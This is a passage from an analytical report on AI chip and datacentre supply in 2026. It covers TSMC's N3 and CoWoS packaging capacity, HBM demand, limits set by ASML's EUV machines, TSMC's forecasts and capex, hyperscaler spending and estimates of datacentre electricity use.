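The extra 0.7 million Rubin GPUs would also need about 1.6 billion gigabits of HBM, since each has 288 gigabytes, the same as the B300. That is a little under 5% of the HBM demand that SemiAnalysis estimated for 2026. Memory makers give up nearly four bits of ordinary DRAM for each bit of HBM4, so they would have to make about 6.5 billion fewer gigabits of ordinary DRAM.

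According to Chiam and colleagues, a 10% fall in sales of phones, PCs and other consumer devices would free 11 billion, so in principle a slump in phone sales could supply both the logic and the memory. But they think memory makers had already planned for a fall of 10 to 15%. Ordinary DRAM had also become about as profitable as HBM, or more so, so AI customers would have to pay more to make switching production to HBM worthwhile.

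Outsiders can't check most of these inputs, because the number of phone wafers, the chips per wafer and each customer's orders come from SemiAnalysis's own models. When the host asked how many gigawatts Google would have by the end of 2027, Patel replied, "Buy my data." A shortage makes that data more valuable, though this doesn't mean the firm exaggerates. Its wafer counts for 2025 were close to Epoch AI's, and the reports from September support its forecast that N3 would stay short. But outsiders can't yet test its 86% figure for 2027.

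### Whether packaging is still short

Chiam and colleagues described CoWoS in March as "Tight but Easing," but reports from later in the year suggest it had not eased. Wei called CoWoS capacity "extremely tight" on TSMC's July 16 earnings call (Wang, 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*). Chen (2026) reported in *TSMC's AI bottleneck spills demand across the semiconductor supply chain* that Nvidia and other AI chipmakers still faced shortages of both advanced wafers and packaging that month. In September, Chen again listed CoWoS as in short supply. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* describes a rumour that, if true, is another sign of scarcity.

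TSMC is nevertheless adding packaging capacity very quickly. AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026), which draws on the Taiwanese outlet TechNews, puts capacity at an estimated 130,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 and 260,000 by 2028. *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026) bases its 2027 figure on market rumours.

| Date | CoWoS wafers a month | Growth from the row above | Source |
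|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 35,000 to 40,000 | | Industry reports |
| End of 2025 | 65,000 to 75,000 | 1.9× | Industry reports |
| End of 2026 | 130,000 | 1.9× | AsiaAI.FYI |
| 2027 | at least 200,000 | 1.5× | Chen |
| 2028 | 260,000 | 1.3× | AsiaAI.FYI |

These are estimates and rumours, and it isn't clear whether the last two rows refer to the start or end of the year.

TSMC's planning could explain much of the apparent conflict. Chiam and colleagues say TSMC takes the N3 shortage into account when it sets CoWoS capacity, because packaging lines would sit idle without chips to package. If so, TSMC adds only enough packaging for the wafers it expects to make, and the lines stay full even as it adds more. Packaging can then be "extremely tight" without limiting the number of accelerators.

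The capacity figures fit this explanation reasonably well. If the table's figures for 2026 and 2027 are for the end of each year and capacity grows steadily between them, TSMC can package about 1.2 million CoWoS wafers in 2026 and 2 million in 2027, an increase of 65%. AI's larger share of N3 would give it 43% more logic wafers in 2027. If N3 output also grew by 15%, logic for AI would rise by the same 65%. The match is only rough because some N3 chips for AI don't need CoWoS, Blackwell needs CoWoS but not N3, and packages are getting bigger.

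TSMC plans its packaging capacity to match the logic it expects to make for AI designers, so it has little to spare if they get more. An AI designer that took over some of the phone makers' wafers would find no spare packaging lines for them. That could be one reason the market still felt so tight in July. Wei also had a commercial reason to stress demand, since he was answering a question about Intel's rival packaging technology.

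TSMC can correct a mistake in planning packaging capacity sooner than one in planning logic capacity. Chen gives equipment lead times of at least seven to nine months, compared with years for a new fab. But in July 2026 equipment makers were waiting for TSMC to allocate its orders. Machines ordered that month would arrive between February and April 2027 at the earliest, so much of the capacity added in 2027 may come in the second half of the year. Suppliers quoted in DIGITIMES's *傳2027年CoWoS月產能至少20萬片 設備廠苦等台積訂單分配完畢* (2026) said crews were working around the clock on almost all of TSMC's new plants.

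TSMC has little left to gain from improving CoWoS yields. *TSMC CoWoS yields top 98% as capacity expands* (Chen, 2026) put them above 98% in May. That gives about 3% more finished chips than the 95% yield used in the earlier worked example.

*TSMC packaging shift could boost AMD CoWoS share and trim Nvidia's allocation* (Yang, 2026) reported that Morgan Stanley expected AMD's share of CoWoS packaging to rise in 2027 and Nvidia's to fall, because AI agents were increasing demand for AMD's processors. But if capacity grows by 65%, Nvidia could lose a third of its share and still receive 10% more wafers.

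### The limit set by EUV machines

Patel expects the main bottleneck to move again by 2028 or 2029, to ASML's EUV machines. He calculated how many machines it takes to make the chips for a gigawatt of Rubin capacity, measuring the work in "passes". In one pass, a machine prints one layer on one whole wafer.

- 55,000 3 nm wafers × 20 EUV passes each = 1.1 million passes
- 6,000 5 nm wafers and 170,000 DRAM wafers = about 0.9 million more
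- 75 wafers an hour × 90% of the hours in a year = about 590,000 passes per machine
- 2 million ÷ 590,000 = 3.4 machines, which he rounds up to 3.5

He then estimated that chipmakers would own about 700 machines by 2030. They already had 250 to 300, and he expected them to add 70 in 2026, 80 in 2027 and a little over 100 a year by the end of the decade. At 3.5 machines per gigawatt, 700 could make the chips for 200 gigawatts of new AI capacity a year.

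OpenAI's Sam Altman wants a gigawatt a week by 2030, which would use only about a quarter of that ceiling. Demand would reach the limit only if several companies got what they want at once. Patel suggests that Anthropic and Google each need about as much as OpenAI, and Elon Musk talks of 100 gigawatts a year in space. Together these amounts come to more than 250 gigawatts a year.

The weakest assumption is the speed of 75 wafers an hour. Each machine can now process about 220, and an ASML executive said a stronger light source would raise that to about 330 by 2030 (Evertiq, 2026). Using 220 instead of 75 would almost triple the ceiling.

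Chip factories rarely run their lithography machines at the rated speed. SemiAnalysis explains in an article on ASML's newer machines that throughput depends on the dose, the energy that reaches the wafer. A layer that needs a higher dose takes longer to expose. Many of the machines in use are also older and slower than the current model.

Output in 2025 offers a rough test. Epoch AI estimates that foundries made about 1.4 million wafers at 3 nm and 2.4 million at 5 nm. At 20 passes per 3 nm wafer and about 13 per 5 nm wafer, that comes to roughly 60 million passes. These would have taken 35 machines at the rated speed, or about 100 at Patel's. Memory, other nodes, development work and newly delivered machines account for some of the rest of the fleet, but they seem unlikely to have occupied more than 200 machines running at full speed. So 75 passes an hour looks like a fair estimate of the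 fleet's speed in 2025, though perhaps not in 2030.

ASML has also raised its production plans since the interview. In July ASML (2026) said it could make about 65 standard EUV machines that year, would add 30% for 2027 and was studying another 30% for 2028. That would mean about 85 machines in 2027 and up to 110 in 2028, reaching Patel's end-of-decade figure two years early. Nordqvist (2026) reported in *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter* that by October the company was looking at ways to go beyond the second 30%.

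The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change to Patel's calculation | AI chips per year, in gigawatts |
|---|---|
| None | 200 |
| 25 EUV passes per N3 wafer, as in the original process | 175 |
| Phones, PCs and other products keep as many advanced logic wafers as in 2025 | 175 |
| Machines delivered in 2030 run for only half that year | 185 |
| ASML makes 110 machines a year from 2028 | 215 |
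| All machines run 50% faster | 300 |
| All machines reach today's rated 220 wafers an hour | 590 |

The 50% case matches the improvement in rated speed that ASML expects by 2030. Not every machine will have the new light source by then, but some older machines can be faster too. Patel left out such gains for simplicity. ASML's sales of service and upgrades rose from €2.5 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to €3.3 billion in the third. A ceiling of 150 to 300 gigawatts a year is therefore easier to defend than a firm 200.

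Factories would have to grow as fast as the number of EUV machines. Chips for 200 gigawatts would take 11 million 3 nm wafers, nearly eight times the world's output in 2025, and 34 million DRAM wafers. TSMC and the memory makers could run out of cleanrooms before they ran out of EUV machines. Future chips will do more computing per watt, so each gigawatt would produce more tokens in 2030 than in 2026.

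In the nearer term, the number of new machines each year matters more than the total. Most existing machines are busy with phone chips, memory and other products, so a new fab needs new ones. The following estimates assume 3.5 machines per gigawatt and that every new machine goes to AI. ASML's 2026 output could support about 19 gigawatts of additional AI chip production a year, its 2027 output about 24 and its 2028 output about 31.

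ASML said in October that its planned capacity would fall short of demand in 2027 and 2028, and some customers were already asking about machines for 2029 and 2030. That supports Patel's view and suggests the shortage may arrive sooner than he expected. But Nordqvist notes that ASML is relying on customers' forecasts, which can change before delivery.

More money alone won't quickly increase the supply of EUV machines. Patel puts the cost of 3.5 machines at about $1.2 billion, compared with $50 billion for the gigawatt of datacentre they make possible, so buyers could easily pay more. But ASML depends on thousands of suppliers, including the German company Zeiss, which makes the mirrors with a small, highly specialised workforce, and ASML's own subsidiary Cymer, which makes the light source. Patel says each company in the chain builds a little less than its customer asks for because it doubts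 that the demand will last. That caution is understandable after decades of booms and busts in the chip industry.

### Other ways to get chips

Outside packaging firms offer the quickest relief. TSMC has sent CoWoS work to Taiwan's ASE, its subsidiary SPIL and the American firm Amkor. Nvidia turned to Amkor to package H200s for China when it heard that export licences were coming, according to Chiam and colleagues. AsiaAI.FYI reports that Nvidia and the cloud companies are also looking to UMC, a Taiwanese foundry that makes older kinds of chip.

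Intel sells a different packaging method, EMIB, which joins neighbouring dies with small silicon bridges set into the package. The original form of CoWoS uses one large interposer instead. Amazon has adopted EMIB to some extent for Trainium, as has Google for the TPU.

These options help only a designer who already has the dies. If TSMC has matched its own packaging to its wafers, outside packaging is mainly useful for wafers TSMC didn't plan for, such as those given up by phone makers. It could also help a designer who has secured N3 wafers but not enough CoWoS.

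Rival foundries could add wafers, but not many. Samsung has entered Nvidia's datacentre supply chain and won orders for Tesla's AI5 and AI6 chips, though TSMC is also making versions of both Tesla chips. Intel has the US government's support, which Chiam and colleagues think will attract some customers. Patel says Apple is talking to other manufacturers because AI demand is leaving it less capacity at TSMC.

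TSMC's rivals together have about 10% of the world's capacity at 5 nm and below, which came to about 380,000 wafers in 2025. If those wafers were as good as TSMC's, all went to AI and came with enough memory, they would provide chips for about 6 gigawatts. That is three times what the extreme phone scenario offers, but Samsung and Intel need much of this capacity for their own products. A designer that switches to either company must adapt its chip to a different process, and any new factories they build will compete with TSMC's for ASML's machines.

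Older nodes avoid that last problem because factories can make 7 nm chips without EUV. The podcaster suggested that 7 nm lines might one day offer about as many wafers as 3 nm. He compared Nvidia's 7 nm A100 with a much newer Blackwell chip and found only a threefold difference in 16-bit arithmetic speed, some of which came from better design.

Patel thinks this could happen if computing becomes valuable enough, but he expects the performance gap to be much wider than threefold. Large models run across many chips, and data moves far more slowly between chips than inside one. Using less dense chips requires more of these slow transfers. For example, he said Blackwell is about 20 times as fast as Hopper when serving DeepSeek or Kimi K2.5 at 100 tokens a second. But most of that gain came from design, so a new 7 nm chip could achieve part of it. Such a chip would still need HBM and advanced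 packaging, so it would ease only the shortage of advanced wafers.

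## What TSMC says and what it builds

The analysts' models depend heavily on TSMC's decisions, which the company discusses with investors on its quarterly earnings calls. On each call, it forecasts its sales and investment with numbers that anyone can check later. From January to October 2026, every change it made to these forecasts was upward.

### A year of forecasts

In January, TSMC expected its 2026 revenue to grow by close to 30% from $122 billion in 2025. It raised this forecast to more than 30% in April and slightly above 40% in July. In October, it raised the forecast again to 44% but left capex unchanged (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged*, 2026).

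| Date of call | Revenue growth forecast for 2026 | Implied revenue | Capex planned for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | close to 30% | $159 billion | $52 to 56 billion |
| April | above 30% | over $159 billion | near the top of that range |
| July | slightly above 40% | just over $171 billion | $60 to 64 billion |
| October | about 44% | $176 billion | $60 to 64 billion |

TSMC's sales forecast grew by $17 billion in nine months. Almost none of that increase can have come from fabs TSMC began in 2026, because Wei said in January that the year's investment would add almost nothing to output in 2026 and only a little in 2027. TSMC must have made more wafers in its existing fabs, increased N2 production faster, charged more, or sold a more expensive mix of chips.

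The accounts don't separate those causes, but they do break down revenue by product. High-performance computing, the category that includes AI accelerators and datacentre CPUs, earned about $18.5 billion in the last quarter of 2025 and $31.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026. That growth accounts for all of the $13 billion rise in TSMC's total revenue between the two quarters. Smartphone revenue fell slightly.

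TSMC forecasts the next quarter much more accurately, though it still errs in the same direction. For the first three quarters of 2026, the tops of its forecast ranges were $35.8 billion, $40.2 billion and $45.8 billion, and its revenue was $35.9 billion, $40.2 billion and $46.7 billion. Revenue matched or exceeded the top of the range each time, which suggests the forecasts are biased low. But they all come from a single boom, and the same method could produce forecasts that are too high once sales turn down, so adding a few percent to TSMC's forecasts may not be reliable.

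TSMC's longer-term forecasts have also risen. In October 2025, it expected revenue from AI accelerators to grow by slightly more than the mid-40s in percent a year from 2024 to 2029. In January it raised that rate to the mid-to-high 50s. Revenue grows 6.4-fold in five years at 45% a year and 9.5-fold at 57%, so the change raised expected AI revenue in 2029 by about half. When an analyst asked for an update in July, Wei said growth was "stronger and stronger and stronger" but gave no number because the figure kept increasing.

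TSMC doesn't publish quarterly accelerator revenue, so outsiders can't yet check that forecast. They can check its forecast for company-wide revenue growth, which TSMC raised in January to about 25% a year over the same period. At that rate, revenue would reach $140 billion in 2026 and $274 billion in 2029. TSMC now expects $176 billion in 2026, so growth would have to slow to 16% a year for revenue to match the 2029 figure. Wei said in July that the next few years would be very good for the company, which suggests that the January forecast is out of date.

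### Asking the customers, and their customers

TSMC plans its capacity by combining top-down and bottom-up estimates of demand, but it hasn't published the details of either. Generally, a bottom-up estimate adds up the chips that each customer plans to make, while a top-down estimate starts from the size of the whole market and works out how many wafers that market needs. The top-down figure is a check on whether customers have counted the same demand more than once.

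TSMC's method doesn't seem to include a forecast of tokens. In October 2025, Wei cited token growth as a reason for confidence in demand. But when Bruce Lu of Goldman Sachs asked in January how much token growth the new AI forecast assumed, Wei said he was still trying to understand it himself. He explained that chips improved so much with each generation that he had "lost the track." TSMC's forecast therefore doesn't independently support estimates that start from token counts.

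On the same call, Gokul Hariharan of JPMorgan asked about fears of an AI bubble. Wei replied that he was "very nervous" about whether the demand was real. He said TSMC was about to invest more than $50 billion, and that doing so carelessly would be a "big disaster". He had spent three or four months talking to customers and all the cloud providers.

The cloud providers' answers satisfied Wei. They showed him evidence that AI was helping their businesses grow and producing financial returns. One said AI had brought more users to its social media service. Wei also checked their finances and found that "they are very rich." He added that AI had helped raise the productivity of TSMC's own fabs by 1 or 2%. At 2025 sales, that would be worth roughly $1 billion to $2.5 billion a year.

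TSMC's own experience gives it a little first-hand evidence of AI demand. The rest of its evidence comes from companies that want it to build more. They lose little by exaggerating their needs unless they have agreed to pay for capacity they don't use. They are wealthy enough to afford the next order, but they may not want to keep buying in 2029. Asked whether the industry could have three to five good years in a row, Wei said, "I do not know," although AI demand looked endless to him. In July he expected strong demand until 2029 or 2030 but wouldn't rule out a dip before then.

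TSMC has also stepped up its own checks on datacentres. According to 张, by October it had sent teams to inspect construction and power supply at American sites, and they reported favourably. These visits can't show whether a finished datacentre will earn enough to fund another.

### What the spending shows

TSMC's investment is stronger evidence of demand than its forecasts because the company loses money if it builds too much. It spent $29.8 billion in 2024 and $40.9 billion in 2025. The 2025 figure was within the forecast of $40 billion to $42 billion given in VectorShift's *2025 q3 summary*, a digest of the October 2025 call. The middle of the current forecast range for 2026 is $62 billion, 52% more than TSMC spent in 2025.

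TSMC's sales have grown almost as fast as its capex, so the increase in spending is a smaller bet on AI than it looks. Capex was about 33% of revenue in 2024, 34% in 2025 and, if the forecasts hold, 35% in 2026. TSMC could have raised that share more if it were convinced that it was far behind demand, since it had $126 billion in cash and securities at the end of September.

The 52% rise in spending adds less than 52% to the capacity that TSMC builds each year, because each unit of capacity now costs more. Wei gave growing demand as the main reason for the July increase and higher equipment prices as the second. TSMC also says it has to invest substantially more for each thousand wafers a month of N2 capacity than for the same amount of N3, and A14 will cost more again.

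TSMC may not spend the full amount by December. Its capex for the first three quarters was $11.1 billion, $15.7 billion and $13.8 billion, or $40.6 billion in total. To reach even the bottom of its range, it must spend $19.4 billion in the fourth quarter, about 24% more than in its biggest quarter so far this year. This is possible because equipment payments can bunch up at the end of a year. TSMC will report its fourth-quarter results in January 2027.

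EconoTimes' *TSMC's 2026 Capital Approvals Reach About $146.6 Billion* (2026) reports a much larger figure, the sum of four packages that TSMC's board approved during the year. An approval lets managers spend the money over several years, so the total isn't comparable with one year's capex. The latest package, $40.9 billion approved in November, includes $19.4 billion for advanced-process tools. It also covers packaging, buildings and the 2027 research budget, according to 金融界's *台积电董事会批准约409.27亿美元资本预算 用于长期产能扩张* (2026).

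The approvals suggest that spending will keep rising. 张 cites 2027 capex forecasts of $85 billion from Goldman Sachs and $90 billion from UBS; the analyst average is $75 billion. TSMC says only that capex from 2026 to 2028 will be significantly higher than the $101 billion it spent in the previous three years. It would easily meet that guidance by holding annual spending at the 2026 budget, for a three-year total of $186 billion.

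Morningstar's analysts read the July increase as a response to the cloud companies raising their budgets for 2027. If that's right, TSMC's capex adds little evidence of AI demand beyond the cloud companies' capex. TSMC is risking a lot of money, but it is relying on its customers' forecasts of that demand.

### How short is the supply?

TSMC's statements about the shortage are weaker evidence because the company gains from them. A customer who expects wafers to stay scarce will order earlier and argue less about the price. *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* (Chen, 2026) cites supply-chain sources who thought the main message of the October call was that TSMC was becoming more willing to assert its bargaining power.

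TSMC's statements are also vague. In July, Robert Sanders of Deutsche Bank said analysts assumed that demand for 3 nm and newer chips was 30 to 50% above what TSMC could supply, and asked whether the real gap was larger. Wei said only that it was "very big". 郑 (2026) reports in *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产* that by October Wei couldn't tell whether the gap would widen or narrow, because customers kept raising their requests while TSMC expanded.

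Any such gap depends on the price, and "very big" describes demand at prices that TSMC has chosen to hold down. Wei said TSMC would not suddenly charge four or five times as much, because its customers couldn't survive it. In January the finance chief, Wendell Huang, said that price rises in recent years had only covered higher costs. If TSMC charged as much as the market would bear, some customers would presumably drop out, and the gap would shrink even if TSMC made no more wafers.

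There are still good reasons to believe the shortage is real. Advertising it sends customers to Samsung and Intel, which TSMC would rather avoid. Gross margin, the share of revenue left after manufacturing costs, rose from 59.9% in 2025 to between 66 and 68% in the first three quarters of 2026, and Huang attributed part of the rise to fuller factories. TSMC doesn't normally add capacity to a node that has reached its planned size, but in April it announced new fabs for N3, a process that had been in production since late 2022. Fabs are expensive, so TSMC is unlikely to be adding them just to strengthen its negotiating position.

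### The new fabs and their dates

| Project | Process | Volume production |
|---|---|---|
| Hsinchu and Kaohsiung, several phases | N2 | since late 2025, with annual capacity set to more than double in 2027 |
| Tainan, new fab | N3 | first half of 2027 |
| Arizona, second fab | N3 | third quarter of 2027 |
| Tainan, additional fab | N3 | first half of 2028 |
| Japan, second fab | N3 | 2028 |
| First A14 production | A14 | 2028 |
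| Arizona, later fabs | N2 and newer, plus packaging | no firm schedule |

Only two new N3 fabs, in Tainan and Arizona, are due to start before 2028. A fab takes one to two years after starting to reach full output, so both will still be ramping up when 2028 begins. Wei said in January that he was looking to 2028 and 2029 for significantly more capacity and hoped the gap would narrow then.

Until then, most of the extra N3 wafers have to come from existing fabs, which have supplied more than TSMC's warnings implied. From the last quarter of 2025 to the third quarter of 2026, the 3 nm share of wafer revenue rose from 28% to 33%, while TSMC's total revenue rose by 39%. This implies that 3 nm revenue grew by about 60% in three quarters, although no new N3 fab had opened.

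TSMC doesn't publish wafer counts, and higher prices probably explain some of that growth. But even if they explain half of it, TSMC was making around 30% more N3 wafers than at the end of 2025. The earlier rough estimate for 2026 assumed a flat 385,000 wafers a quarter, which would then be too low. Besides converting N5 tools and shifting work between nodes, TSMC increased the output of each fab. Revenue from 5 nm still rose by about a tenth, so the conversions hadn't visibly reduced production at that node. These methods have a limit, though, because TSMC can convert each tool only once.

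N2 could bring more relief in 2027 than the new N3 fabs. TSMC's revenue from N2 roughly tripled between the second and third quarters of 2026. Earlier in the year TSMC projected that N2 capacity would grow about 70% a year from 2026 to 2028, and in July Wei said the figure was now higher. AI chip designers can use N2 directly, as AMD does, and phone makers that move to N2 leave N3 wafers for other customers.

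Later projects are harder to count. 郑 reports that nearly 20 fabs are under construction around the world, and that over the next several years TSMC will build 13 in Taiwan, for leading-edge chips and packaging, and five or six elsewhere. The planned fabs total 18 or 19, so the two statements may describe the same fabs, including some where work has barely begun.

TSMC has pledged $265 billion for Arizona, including $100 billion added in July. Wei said the new money would pay for at least four more fabs but that the schedule would depend on the market. The whole pledge is more than four times TSMC's 2026 budget, and the company is also building in Taiwan, Japan and Germany. The pledge is better understood as an option to build if demand lasts than as capacity due by a set date.

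The plans for Texas are even less certain. In October, Wei said TSMC had sent teams there to look at sites, according to ABC News' *Taiwan chipmaker TSMC explores Texas investment to expand production in the US* (2026). He was also discussing whether TSMC could use part of Terafab, a chip factory that Elon Musk's companies plan to build in the state. Wei was flexible about who would own the plant but insisted that TSMC run it. Earlier that month, Musk had written that his companies would "build and run the fab" and that TSMC could at most sublease part of it.

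TSMC and Musk may find it hard to agree. Musk wants to modify standard chipmaking equipment and build his own machines for the steps that hold up production (박, 2026, *TSMC 회장 "테라팹 운영은 우리가"…머스크에 선긋기*). People in the industry fear that a customer so closely involved could learn a manufacturer's methods and become its competitor, though Wei didn't raise that concern. Intel had already joined the project in April. Even if TSMC signs a deal soon, the factory will take two to three years to build and won't relieve the shortage before 2028.

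### Whether TSMC builds too little

The technology analyst Ben Thompson thinks TSMC's caution has already cost the AI industry a great deal of money. In Stratechery's *TSMC Risk*, written in January 2026, he pointed out that TSMC's capex fell in both 2023 and 2024, just as ChatGPT was setting off a surge of spending by the cloud companies. By its own figures, TSMC invested about $66 billion in 2021 and 2022 together, then about $60 billion over the next two years. Thompson called TSMC the brake on the AI boom and blamed those flat budgets for the current shortage, since fabs take years to build.

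Thompson doesn't think TSMC is behaving irrationally. If it builds too much, it pays for the empty fabs. If it builds too little, it loses some sales, but its customers lose much more because they can't sell AI services without chips. By staying cautious, TSMC passes the risk on to the cloud companies, whose losses are harder to see because they are sales that never happen. Thompson suggests these losses could reach hundreds of billions of dollars, but he doesn't show how he got that figure.

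He concludes that asking TSMC to build more won't work, because TSMC would have to take on a risk it has already declined. TSMC would invest more only if it feared losing business to Samsung or Intel, whose new fabs would also add to the world's chipmaking capacity. But a chip designer that switches to either company risks a worse product and years of delay, so each designer sensibly stays with TSMC, and Samsung and Intel don't get the orders they need to catch up.

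TSMC has serious reasons to be cautious about adding capacity. Most of a foundry's costs are fixed once it has built the fab, so they don't fall when orders do. TSMC invested $167 billion in the five years to 2025, and each new node costs more than the last. Nobody can predict what demand will be when a fab started today opens, and a glut would lower the price of every wafer TSMC sells, including those from its older fabs. Huang has promised shareholders a "disciplined" approach that keeps the factories busy through good years and bad.

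If TSMC writes off this year's $62 billion of spending over five years, its costs rise by about $12 billion a year. Operating profit in 2026 should be a little over $100 billion, so leaving everything TSMC buys this year idle would cut annual profit by about 12%. Repeating the mistake three years running would cut it by 36%. The real damage would be greater, because a slump that bad would also empty older fabs and push prices down. Even so, TSMC's current profits would let it absorb quite a large error, which supports Thompson's view that it could take more risk.

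Thompson's explanation of the shortage fits 2026 better than 2025. In 2025, designers of AI chips used only about a tenth of the world's advanced logic, and the shortages they faced were in packaging and high-bandwidth memory. So TSMC's low spending on fabs in 2023 and 2024 can't have caused most of the scarcity that the cloud companies were describing when he wrote. TSMC was responsible for the packaging shortage, but packaging lines are quicker to add than fabs, and TSMC doesn't make the memory.

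TSMC has also raised its budget since then. Thompson used an increase of 32% for 2026, but by July the increase was 52%, although no rival had yet taken a large share of TSMC's business. Wei attributed the change to demand, pressure from customers and inflation. But he also said that TSMC always considers the competition when it plans capacity. In October he said the company had no intention of leaving business to others, and on the same call he confirmed its interest in Texas, six months after Intel had joined Terafab. Customers and competitors both gave TSMC reason to expand, and it's impossible to tell from its accounts which mattered more.

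"Only competition" is probably too strong, since customers can also take the risk back by contract. Nvidia took back some of it by placing orders it couldn't cancel, which Patel says helped it secure more N3 wafers than its rivals. Terafab could shift more of it to the customer. If Musk's companies paid for the building and the tools and TSMC ran them, those companies would bear most of the cost of an idle fab.

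Competition would also take years to have an effect. Wei said in January that a customer needs two to three years to design a chip for a new process and one to two more to ramp up production, so a designer that moved an order to Intel at the end of 2026 would get large volumes between about 2029 and 2031. As long as ASML's machines are scarce, some of those a second foundry bought would otherwise have gone to TSMC.

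### Dependence on Taiwan

Most of TSMC's factories, and so most of the world's capacity for advanced chips, are in Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. Thompson notes that Chinese missiles could destroy them without an invasion. The overseas fabs will reduce this dependence only slowly. TSMC has said that about 30% of its capacity at N2 and beyond will be in Arizona once it has built the full cluster there, which leaves most of the rest in Taiwan. It also starts each new node in Taiwan, close to its research staff, so the newest chips will be the last to be made elsewhere. In January 2026, chips made in Arizona still had to go to Taiwan for packaging, and TSMC was applying for permits to build its first packaging plant in the state. An interruption to gas imports is another danger, because the island relies on them for power. When conflict in the Middle East threatened shipments in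 April, TSMC told investors that it expected no near-term disruption and that the government had secured enough gas to last until at least May.

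## Datacentre construction and electricity records

TSMC sent teams to American building sites because chips can't be used until they are installed in a building with power. Datacentres are easier to observe than chip orders because their owners report spending every quarter and satellites photograph the buildings. But many published power figures depend partly on estimates of chips sold, so it is hard to tell from them whether the world is short of chips or of places to run them.

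### Spending by the largest buyers

Fitzgerald (2026) added up the accounts of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta in *Follow the CAPEX*. The four spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. That quarter's total was also 84% of what they spent in all of 2024, which implies about $250 billion for that year. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, reports in *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* that five large technology companies spent more than $400 billion in 2025.

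| Company | Capex, Q3 2026 | 2026 forecast in January | 2026 forecast in October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $79 billion | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Google | $51 billion | $175 to 185 billion | $195 to 205 billion |
| Microsoft | about $45 billion | over $140 billion (Fitzgerald's estimate) | $170 billion |
| Meta | $35 billion | $115 to 135 billion | $135 to 145 billion |
| Total | over $210 billion | over $640 billion | $720 to 740 billion |

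The total depends on what analysts include. EconoTimes' *Big Tech Earnings Put AI Returns in Focus Ahead of Fed Decision* (2026) cites a July estimate by the data firm FactSet of nearly $800 billion for 2026. This estimate adds finance leases and customer prepayments.

None of the four companies has given a figure for 2027. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Google expects its capex to "increase significantly." Fitzgerald thinks a combined $1 trillion is likely, about 37% more than in 2026. Google has signed $924 billion of future purchase commitments, more than four times its 2026 capex. But the four companies' free cash flow, the cash left after capex, fell to $62 billion in the year to September from $209 billion a year earlier. In the third quarter it was negative at Amazon, Google and Meta. The companies would probably have to borrow or earn much more to keep increasing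 their spending at this rate.

Epoch AI estimates that a datacentre costs $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, which is the power its computing equipment draws. This includes $26 billion for servers and networking and $12 billion for land, buildings and electrical work. Cooling and other overheads add to a site's power use, so the cost per gigawatt of total site power is closer to $30 billion. At that price, the four companies' $730 billion of capex would pay for about 24 gigawatts. The true figure is lower, because Amazon's capex includes its warehouses and some of the money goes into buildings that will open in later years.

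### Gigawatts running and under construction

Epoch AI estimates the power of individual sites mainly from their cooling equipment. Nearly all the electricity that enters a datacentre turns into heat, so the number and size of the fans on the roof show roughly how much power the building can use. When Epoch AI knows how many chips a site has, it uses the more reliable method of multiplying that number by the power each chip needs. Permits for backup generators and gas turbines provide another check. By Epoch AI's own analysis, its estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time.

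In late November 2026, Epoch AI was tracking 99 AI datacentres with a total IT power capacity of 15.7 gigawatts, or 20.4 gigawatts including cooling and other overheads. For comparison, New York City's peak demand is 11 gigawatts. The average site uses only 60 to 80% of its capacity.

The next table, from Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), lists the five sites with the largest planned capacity. The figures for running capacity are from late November. Three of these sites aren't in Epoch AI's top five by running capacity, so each must be running below the fifth-placed site's 636 megawatts.

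| Site | IT power running | IT power planned | Expected completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin | under 636 MW | 2,263 MW | 2028 |
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | 1,037 MW | 1,925 MW | 2028 |
| OpenAI Stargate New Mexico | under 636 MW | 1,750 MW | 2028 |
| Meta Hyperion | under 636 MW | 1,632 MW | 2028 |
| Colossus 2, Memphis | 1,246 MW | 1,531 MW | 2027 |

These five sites have at least 4.9 gigawatts still to come. Sites can grow quickly. Epoch AI's figure for Colossus 2 rose from 946 megawatts at the start of November to 1,246 by the end, though part of the increase could be a revised estimate. Epoch AI found that, since mid-2024, the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months and the record for computing capacity every seven. Computing capacity has grown faster because newer chips do more work per watt.

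Epoch AI estimates that it tracks 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a range of 30 to 79%. Dividing 20.4 gigawatts by that share gives about 44 gigawatts worldwide, or 26 to 68 across the range. Epoch AI calculates its coverage by comparing the sites it has found with the chips that companies have sold. This method would probably count chips in storage as running at sites nobody has found yet, so scaling up the satellite data can't show how many chips are idle.

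### Electricity estimates

The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* puts the electricity use of all datacentres at 485 terawatt-hours in 2025 and projects 950 in 2030, around 3% of world electricity demand. These totals include ordinary datacentres that run websites and company software.

The figure of 485 terawatt-hours is an estimate, not a metered total. According to Mytton, in *AI data center energy in 2026*, the IEA extended a method that Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory uses for the United States. The laboratory starts from shipments of computing equipment, then applies assumptions about how heavily the equipment is used and how much power its buildings need for cooling. In its 2024 report, the laboratory estimated that US datacentres used 176 terawatt-hours in 2023, or 4.4% of the country's electricity, and would use 325 to 580 terawatt-hours by 2028. The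 Electric Power Research Institute starts instead from construction projects and assumes that some won't be completed.

Estimates of datacentres' worldwide electricity use differ widely, even for past years. Bayern Innovativ's *What impact does AI have on electricity consumption?* (2026) reports that the Statistical Review of World Energy gives 788 terawatt-hours for 2025, 62% more than the IEA's estimate. The two sources must define a datacentre differently, perhaps in whether they include cryptocurrency mining or small server rooms. Their growth figures are closer, at 20% and 17%.

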